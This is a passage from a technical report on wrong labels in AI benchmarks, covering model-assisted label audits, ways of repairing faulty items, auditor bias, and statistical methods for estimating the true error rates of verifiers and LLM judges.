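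In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used several language models instead of training one. They took 640 examples from four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Four models judged each example with four prompts, and the team averaged the probabilities.

The combined verdict disagreed with 182 of the original labels. Two experts reviewed the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' verdict, and agreed with the models in 84 cases. At least 13% of the labels were therefore wrong, with rates from 6% to 21% across the four datasets. When the models were over 95% confident, they were right in more than two-thirds of the disputes.

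Replacing all 182 disputed labels with the models' verdicts, without expert review or a confidence threshold, would have fixed 84 errors and introduced 98 new ones. The experts did not review the training data, so there Nahum and colleagues changed a label or removed an example only when the models disputed the label with high confidence. This improved a smaller model trained on the data by up to 4%, and changing labels worked better than removing examples.

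### Correcting or deleting a faulty item

Once reviewers have confirmed a fault, they can correct the answer key, accept more answers, change the tests, rewrite the problem or delete the item. Each remedy also changes the benchmark's difficulty and the share of candidate answers that are correct, and both can affect a verifier's score.

Correcting a wrong key usually makes a hard item easier. At the rates assumed earlier, correcting the key for the horse-racing problem would change 8,000 of its 10,000 labels from "incorrect" to "correct". Repairs to Terminal-Bench had a similar effect. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were rated hard, and five went from a pass rate of at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

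Some repairs change the problem rather than the answer key or tests. In one Terminal-Bench task, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this, so the maintainers added the rule to the instructions. A verifier benchmark built on that task would then need new candidates, because the old ones come from models that weren't given the rule. When a repair corrects only the key or tests, the old candidates just need new labels.

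Accepting several answers suits an ambiguous question, such as the one about the days between Monday and Friday. But adding the right answer without removing a wrong one leaves false positive labels in place. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows how much this can matter with ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark of images that a model failed. On the half that comes from ImageNet, adding the classes that annotators had found in each image raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Also rejecting original labels for objects that were not in the image removed credit for 13% of the model's apparent successes and shrank the gain to one point, from 64.3% to 65.3% on a slightly smaller set.

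Extra tests generally make a task harder, because they reject programs that used to pass. Yu and colleagues classified 100 patches that the original SWE-bench tests accepted and their new tests rejected. Of these, 46 had faulty logic, 29 were incomplete fixes, 13 confused data types and 12 failed on boundary cases such as empty inputs. In a verifier benchmark, relabeling such patches as incorrect can lower a verifier's score even though the labels are more accurate. The stronger HumanEval tests probably had this effect. A custom checker for a problem with several valid outputs has the opposite effect to extra tests, since it mainly changes labels from "incorrect" to "correct".

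Deleting a question is the simplest remedy, and it may be the only one when the question has no defensible answer. *VerifierBench* excluded 45 tasks, 35 of them because the program that read Terminal-Bench's results counted skipped tests as passed. Correcting that program might have allowed some of those 35 to be kept.

Deleting flagged items usually makes a benchmark easier, because audits tend to flag hard ones. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The rise does not prove that the flags were right, because removing sound but difficult tasks would also raise the average.

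Deleting flagged tasks can also be wasteful. Going by the figures in Buchanan and colleagues, their auditor flagged about 35 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. Deleting all 35 would have removed 15 tasks that the maintainers left alone. Eight of the 54 remaining tasks (15%) would still have been faulty, compared with 31% at the start.

A benchmark can stay hard after its builders delete suspect items, if they check the rest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers had got wrong and kept only those for which two relabellings both gave the original label and no other. A separate group of models scored 22% on all 5,735 and 44% on the 444 that remained, so the remaining images were still difficult. A verifier benchmark reduced that much could not distinguish verifiers with close scores.

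### When the auditor resembles the verifier

The main objection to model-assisted repair is that an auditing model will not flag a wrong label if it makes the same mistake, so repair can favour verifiers built on models similar to it. This objection came up earlier with the fact-checker MiniCheck.

This can happen even if people make every final decision correctly. Suppose 60 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and verifiers K and L each misjudge 100 candidates. K makes exactly the same mistakes as the auditor. Of the 60 wrong labels, 20 match a mistake by K, another 20 match a mistake by L, and 20 match neither. The auditor flags every label it disagrees with, and reviewers resolve each flag correctly.

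| | True value | Measured before repair | Measured after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| K's accuracy | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| L's accuracy | 90% | 88% | 88% |

The repair fixes 40 wrong labels and introduces no errors, so the share of correct labels rises from 94% to 98%. But the 20 wrong labels that remain all match K's mistakes, so K now appears to lead by four points, although the comparison was fair before the repair.

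Real audits can have the same bias. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, a label could change only if the four auditing models, combined, disagreed with it. The repair therefore could not lower their combined accuracy, which rose from about 72% to 85%. In a ranking of nine models, two of the auditing models moved up, GPT-4 from third to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on data from the same four datasets, fell from second to eighth.

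Bias is one possible explanation. Another is that DeBERTa-v3 learned the annotators' mistakes in training and lost credit for repeating them. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 12%, almost as much as GPT-4's 15%, even though the audit did not use GPT-4o. But GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-4, so the two models may share some mistakes.

An obvious safeguard is to use auditing models from different companies. Tu and colleagues used five models from three companies, and each found faults that the others missed. Counting partial matches, all five missed only one of the 24 faults. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* also found that when GPT-5.4 could run a task itself, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code, while Gemini mostly did not.

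But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as suggested by the earlier finding that nine judges provide about two independent votes. When Buchanan and colleagues ran their workflow with Claude Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.4, the two agreed closely on which tasks were faulty and why. They warn that this agreement measures consistency, not correctness. After the repairs, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the general trend predicted, while one using GPT-5.4 gained less than predicted. If each model's audit had simply favoured agents using that model, both agents should have gained more than predicted.

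The reference used to test an auditor can depend on a similar model. The Terminal-Bench maintainers used the Buchanan and colleagues workflow to find some of the faults they repaired. Wang and colleagues treat these repairs as independent evidence because the maintainers had not seen the findings of the auditor being tested. But Wang's and Buchanan's teams both tested their auditors with Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the 67% in the table above may be agreement between similar auditors.

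A reviewer who reads a model's explanation first may be too willing to accept it. Blind review prevents this problem, which could arise in the procedure of Truong and colleagues, where experts check the model's reasons. The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues saw no verdicts, but they saw only disputed examples. Mixing in undisputed examples would have made the review more thoroughly blind and might have revealed errors that the models shared with the annotators.

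Human adjudication and execution can both stop an auditor from adding its own mistakes to the labels. They don't help with errors the auditor never flags, and K gained its lead from such errors. Blind review doesn't help with them either if reviewers see only flagged items.

Versioned releases make the bias easier to notice. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering each release and publishing a record of every change. Researchers could then score a verifier on both the old and new labels and see whether its gains come from changes that a related model proposed. The record would still omit wrong labels that were never corrected.

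To find those, people have to examine some items that no model flagged. *Hard or Mislabeled?* did this for 200 images from ImageNet-A, using one annotator who saw no model outputs. The annotator could decide on 140 of them and found 14 wrong labels. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as judges, had agreed that the label was wrong for only one of the 14. The same pair had found 72% of the wrong labels in another set of images, selected by ImageNet-Hard's rule, so an auditor's success on one benchmark may not reliably predict how many errors it misses in another.

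## Estimating and bounding verifier quality when some labels stay wrong

Even careful correction leaves some labels wrong. Researchers who know how often the labels are wrong can still calculate a verifier's true error rates if the verifier's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. Otherwise, people have to recheck a random sample of candidates, including some on which the verifier and the label agree.

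### Calculating true rates from measured ones

The calculation reverses the earlier formulas for measured rates. As before, s and f are the verifier's true and false positive rates, a is the chance that a wrong candidate gets the label "correct", and b is the chance that a correct one gets the label "incorrect". Let c be the share of all candidates labelled correct, u the share that are labelled correct and accepted, and v the share that are labelled incorrect and accepted. Under conditional independence,

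s = [(1 − a)u − av] / (c − a)

f = [(1 − b)v − bu] / (1 − b − c).

The share of candidates that are actually correct is (c − a)/(1 − a − b), so only a and b have to be obtained separately.

In the running example, a tenth of the programs are correct, a = 0.05, b = 0 and c = 0.145. Verifier X has u = 0.09725 and v = 0.04275. The formulas give s = 0.09025/0.095, or 95%, and f = 0.04275/0.855, or 5%. These are X's true rates.

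Medical researchers call this the Staquet correction. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied it to a cell test for precancerous changes that had been scored against a biopsy with 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89% and its estimated specificity from 89% to 96%. Choi and colleagues give equivalent equations for a language model scored against imperfect human labels.

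Verifier Y accepts every wrong program that the tests pass, so it has u = 0.14 and v = 0. The formulas give a false positive rate of zero and a true positive rate of 140%, which is impossible. The values of a and b are exact and there are 20,000 candidates, so the independence assumption must be wrong.

In practice, an impossible result can have other causes. If a researcher assumed a was 6% instead of 5%, X's corrected true positive rate would be 105%, and at 4% it would be 87%. Published error rates for the same contest tests differ by far more than one point. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated tests with independent errors and still got impossible values when samples were small, and when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease.

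Independence can also fail when the corrected rates look believable. Suppose verifier Q accepts only half of the correct programs, plus the same 900 mislabelled ones as Y. Its corrected rates are 95% and 0%, which look better than X's, but its true rates are 50% and 5%. When Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated tests whose errors were related, the correction did poorly unless the relation was very weak. Gupta and Joshi describe the same limit in training, where corrections that assume one error rate per class fail if the errors depend on the question.

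### Bounds without independence

Known label error rates limit what a verifier's true error rates can be, even if nobody knows how often the verifier and the labels are wrong on the same answers. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating medical tests without a perfect reference, mentions one method that reports such upper and lower bounds instead of a single value.

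Verifier Y accepts 2,800 of the 2,900 programs labelled correct, but only 2,000 of those 2,900 are actually correct. At least 800 of the programs it accepts must therefore be wrong, so its false positive rate is at least 4.4%. The table gives the ranges for all three verifiers.

| Verifier | Measured accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90.95% | 52–97% | 4.8–9.8% | 86.5–95.5% |
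| Y | 99.5% | 95–100% | 4.4–5.0% | 95.0–96.0% |
| Q | 95.0% | 50–95% | 0–5.0% | 90.5–99.5% |

The range for Y's true accuracy is much narrower than Q's. Y accepts so many of the programs labelled correct that it must accept most of the mislabelled ones among them. Q accepts 1,900 of the programs labelled correct, and all 1,900 could really be correct.

### Rechecking a random sample

A narrower estimate requires new labels. Researchers usually sort candidates into four groups by whether the verifier accepted them and what their old label was. People relabel a random sample from each group, and researchers weight each group's results by its size.

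Here is how that could work for Y. There is no fourth group because Y never accepts a program labelled incorrect.

| Group | Candidates | Rechecked | Found correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, labelled correct | 2,800 | 385 | 261 |
| Rejected, labelled correct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected, labelled incorrect | 17,100 | 300 | 0 |

If the team had rechecked only the 100 programs in the middle row, where Y and the label disagree, it would have found that the label was right and Y was wrong every time. No label would have changed, and Y's measured accuracy would have stayed at 99.5%. The recheck would have missed all 900 of the wrong programs that Y accepts, because they are in the first row, where Y and the label agree.

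Choi and colleagues distinguish what the checked candidates prove from what random sampling makes likely. Rechecking the 100 disagreements proves that Y is wrong on those 100 but doesn't show whether it is right on the other 19,900, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 99.5%. Checking a random sample from every group makes it possible to estimate how often Y is right on the rest.

The figure of 385 comes from a standard formula. To estimate a share q to within d, with 95% confidence, a team needs about 1.96² × q(1 − q)/d² candidates. This number is largest when q = 0.5, and a margin of five percentage points then requires 385 candidates.

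In this sample 124 of the 385 programs are wrong, or 32%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 37%. Applying that rate to the whole group gives about 902 wrong programs that Y accepted. If all 17,100 programs in the last row are also wrong, Y's false positive rate is 902/18,002, or 5.0%, with an interval of 4.3% to 5.7%. Weighting greatly lowers Y's error rate, from 29% (224 of the 785 rechecked programs) to 5%.

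The true positive rate is harder to estimate, because the last row may contain undetected correct programs. Even if a sample of 300 contains none, up to about 1% of that group, or 170 programs, could be correct. Y's true positive rate is 95% if there are none and about 88% if there are 170. Lowering that upper limit to 20 programs would take a sample of around 2,600. A team that mainly wants to know which accepted answers are wrong therefore needs a much smaller audit than one that also wants to know how many right answers the verifier misses.

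How a team divides its checks between groups of answers also affects precision. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. They also describe a two-stage design that checks about ten candidates per group and then uses the remaining labels mostly on large groups with mixed results.

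Several candidates for the same problem provide less information than the same number from different problems, because one wrong key can affect them all. If the label errors of n candidates for one problem have an average correlation of ρ, those candidates provide about as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ten candidates per problem and a correlation of 0.5, 385 checks would be equivalent to only about 70 independent ones, so it is better to spread the audit over many problems.

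Medical researchers call rechecking only the disagreements "discrepancy analysis". *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a recent evaluation of a respiratory virus test, handles such data cautiously. The researchers ran a third test on 86 disagreements, and its result matched the new test's in 55 of them. They reported this but did not use it to reclassify any result, because the third test was itself imperfect and they had not run it on the agreements.

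Random auditing also works when automated judges share mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses judges to help predict the human label, while people check a random part of the data. In simulations, the confidence intervals stayed valid when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. Bad judges only increase the number of human labels the method needs.

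### Recent estimators for model judges

Most recent work on correcting for judge errors aims to measure the model being judged rather than the judge. It uses a language model as a judge to estimate how often another model is right, then corrects that estimate for the judge's errors.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

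true accuracy = (share accepted − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge accepts 60% of its answers, and the formula turns this back into 50%. In practice, s and f are estimated from a small human-labelled sample, so the team's confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both that sample and the main test set. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, this interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

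These intervals can be wide. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points across.

The human-labelled sample can have a different share of right answers from the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. But those rates can differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The paper recommends estimating a judge's errors separately for each model it judges.

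In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The passing threshold is stricter when there are few human labels. Suppose the limit is 25% and a judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. The judge would then flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, 25 of them for failures, a model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers. If the judge's rates were known exactly, the threshold would be about 29%. The test's bound on false approvals is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow.

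An alternative method, prediction-powered inference, usually detected safe models more often in the experiments. It takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the small sample, without modelling the judge's two error rates.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It chooses the values that make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, but limits the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Making separate estimates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest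 when human labels were scarce. The estimate can be biased if the judge's true error rates lie outside the allowed range.

A team with a fixed number of human labels might do better to label the model's answers directly than to use a judge. Choi and colleagues found that using a judge saved human labels for only six of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly about 84% of the time, yet using it would take four times as many human labels as checking those answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, using a judge saved labels for none of the pairs. These comparisons assume that the team can choose how many right and wrong answers to label, which in practice requires extra screening.

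Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges beat direct human checking on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

### When the judge is the thing being measured

All of these methods treat the human labels as true. Most use the judge's error rates only as a step towards another model's score, whereas in evaluating a verifier, the error rates are what we want to measure. Adding verdicts on answers that have no human labels helps little, since these mainly show how often the verifier accepts an answer.

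The methods are still useful if the benchmark's existing labels are treated as the unreliable judge and the candidates that the verifier accepts as the answers being judged. The accuracy of those answers is the verifier's precision. X accepts 2,800 programs, and 69.5% of them pass the tests. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives X's true precision as (0.695 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 67.9%. Applying the same formula to the rejected programs gives the share of them that were correct.

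This works only if the labels are as accurate for accepted candidates as for the sample used to measure their errors. If that sample comes from all candidates, this is the same conditional independence condition as before. The condition fails for Y because every wrong program that Y accepts is labeled "correct". Among accepted programs, a is then 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero. The tests contain no information about which of Y's accepted programs are right, so somebody has to recheck them.

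Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem. A team starts with Y's measured accuracy of 99.5% and rechecks 1,000 candidates chosen at random from all 20,000. In about 45 of them, Y and the label agree but are both wrong. The team subtracts that 4.5% from 99.5% to get a corrected accuracy of 95%, give or take 1.3 points, without assuming anything about how the errors overlap.

But scoring Y on the 1,000 new labels alone would give a margin of 1.4 points. The old labels save hardly any work because they are wrong almost as often as Y is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a related proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

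The people doing the rechecking also make mistakes. If they accept 1% of wrong programs, they would appear to find about 171 correct programs among the 17,100 that both Y and the tests reject. Y's estimated true positive rate would then fall from 95% to about 88%.

Choi and colleagues show how to correct for human errors when a better-checked sample reveals how common they are. The estimate of that error rate adds its own uncertainty, which more ordinary labels cannot remove. If the labelers' reliability is unknown and each candidate has only one human label, the true accuracy generally can't be determined without further assumptions. Feng and colleagues leave unreliable human labels to future work.

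### Inferring the truth from several imperfect sources

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without trusted labels. They collect verdicts from several imperfect sources, such as two test suites and a model judge, and infer each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model (1979), which was designed for human annotators.

The simplest case has three sources, each as accurate on right candidates as on wrong ones. Let g be a source's accuracy minus its error rate, so a source with 90% accuracy has g = 0.8. If two sources make independent errors, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate equals the product of their g values. Three sources form three pairs, which gives enough equations to solve for all three g values. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each product is 0.64, each g is 0.8, and each source is 90% accurate.

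Now suppose that all three sources are 90% accurate but the first two always make the same mistakes. They agree with each other every time and with the third source 82% of the time. The same equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the first two and 82% for the third. The shared mistakes raise the estimates for the first two sources and lower the estimate for the third, which is the only source that could be used to detect those mistakes. If the first two sources were a verifier and a test suite that missed the same errors, the verifier would appear perfect.

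Data from three sources generally cannot show whether the sources' errors are related. Three sources that each accept or reject produce eight combinations of verdicts, and so seven independent frequencies. The model already has seven unknowns (the share of correct candidates and two error rates per source), so no frequencies are left to estimate how the errors are related. A fourth source adds more frequencies than unknowns, but researchers still have to assume something about which sources share errors.

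Weaver (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025) uses this approach to combine many weak verifiers. It estimates their accuracies from their verdicts and uses a small labelled set to estimate the share of correct answers. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts Weaver and explicitly states the assumption that the verifiers' votes are independent once the true label is fixed. *FUSE* (2026) combines verifiers without any labelled data. These systems are meant to select good answers, and they may do that well even if their estimates of each verifier's accuracy are poor.

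The independence assumption fits panels of language models poorly. The earlier finding that nine judges are worth about two votes comes from Kohli, who tested models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the truth. On one dataset of 1,000 items, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72%, about the same as its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right when they all agreed.

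Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) found that three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate on pairs of responses, had an average error correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

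Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels rather than shared mistakes, because a wrong label makes every judge that gives the right answer look wrong at the same time. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three judges with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this with ten weaker judges, whose own errors are much more common than label errors.

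Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse, so measuring that average isn't enough to fix the problem. They recommend using a small trusted set to measure each judge's accuracy and identify shared mistakes.

### What a verifier report should state

Readers need to know where the labels came from to interpret a score, so a report should name the benchmark version, the models that wrote the candidates, and the source of the labels (an answer key and grader, or a test suite). Gupta and Joshi propose a checklist for reporting on training that also includes the method for extracting answers, audited reference labels, and the release of verdicts and code.

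It should then give the audited error rate of the labels in each direction. In the audit of Y, about 5% of wrong programs had the label "correct". The audit found no correct programs labelled incorrect, but given the sample size, up to about 8% of correct programs could have that label. Reporting only a combined error rate would hide how uncertain the second figure is.

The report also has to explain how the audit chose its candidates. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, does this well. Its candidates were 1,140 questions on which models' answers differed from the answer key. An automatic check covered 998 of them and marked the key wrong on 238, or 23.8% (interval 21.3% to 26.6%). The paper says that this rate does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole. Human reviewers confirmed 46 of the 50 automatic decisions they checked.

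Evaluators should report the verifier's true and false positive rates both as measured and as corrected, with an interval for each corrected rate. For Y, the measured false positive rate is zero and the corrected rate is 5.0%, with an interval of 4.3% to 5.7%. The measured true positive rate is 96.6%, and the corrected rate is 95% but could be as low as 88%. If the correction assumes independent errors, evaluators should state that assumption and also give the wider bounds.

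Finally, the report should state whether the ranking of verifiers holds across those bounds. Y's measured accuracy is more than eight percentage points higher than X's. But X's true accuracy could be as high as 95.5% and Y's as low as 95.0%, so the bounds don't establish that Y is more accurate.

A separate audit can settle such a comparison with fairly little checking, because only candidates on which the two verifiers disagree affect the gap between them. Checking only disagreements is therefore safe when comparing two verifiers, though not when scoring a single one, as long as the disagreements are between the verifiers and not with the label. X and Y disagree on about 9% of the programs. A random sample of 200 of those would show that each verifier is right about half the time, which puts the true gap at zero, give or take about 1.3 points.
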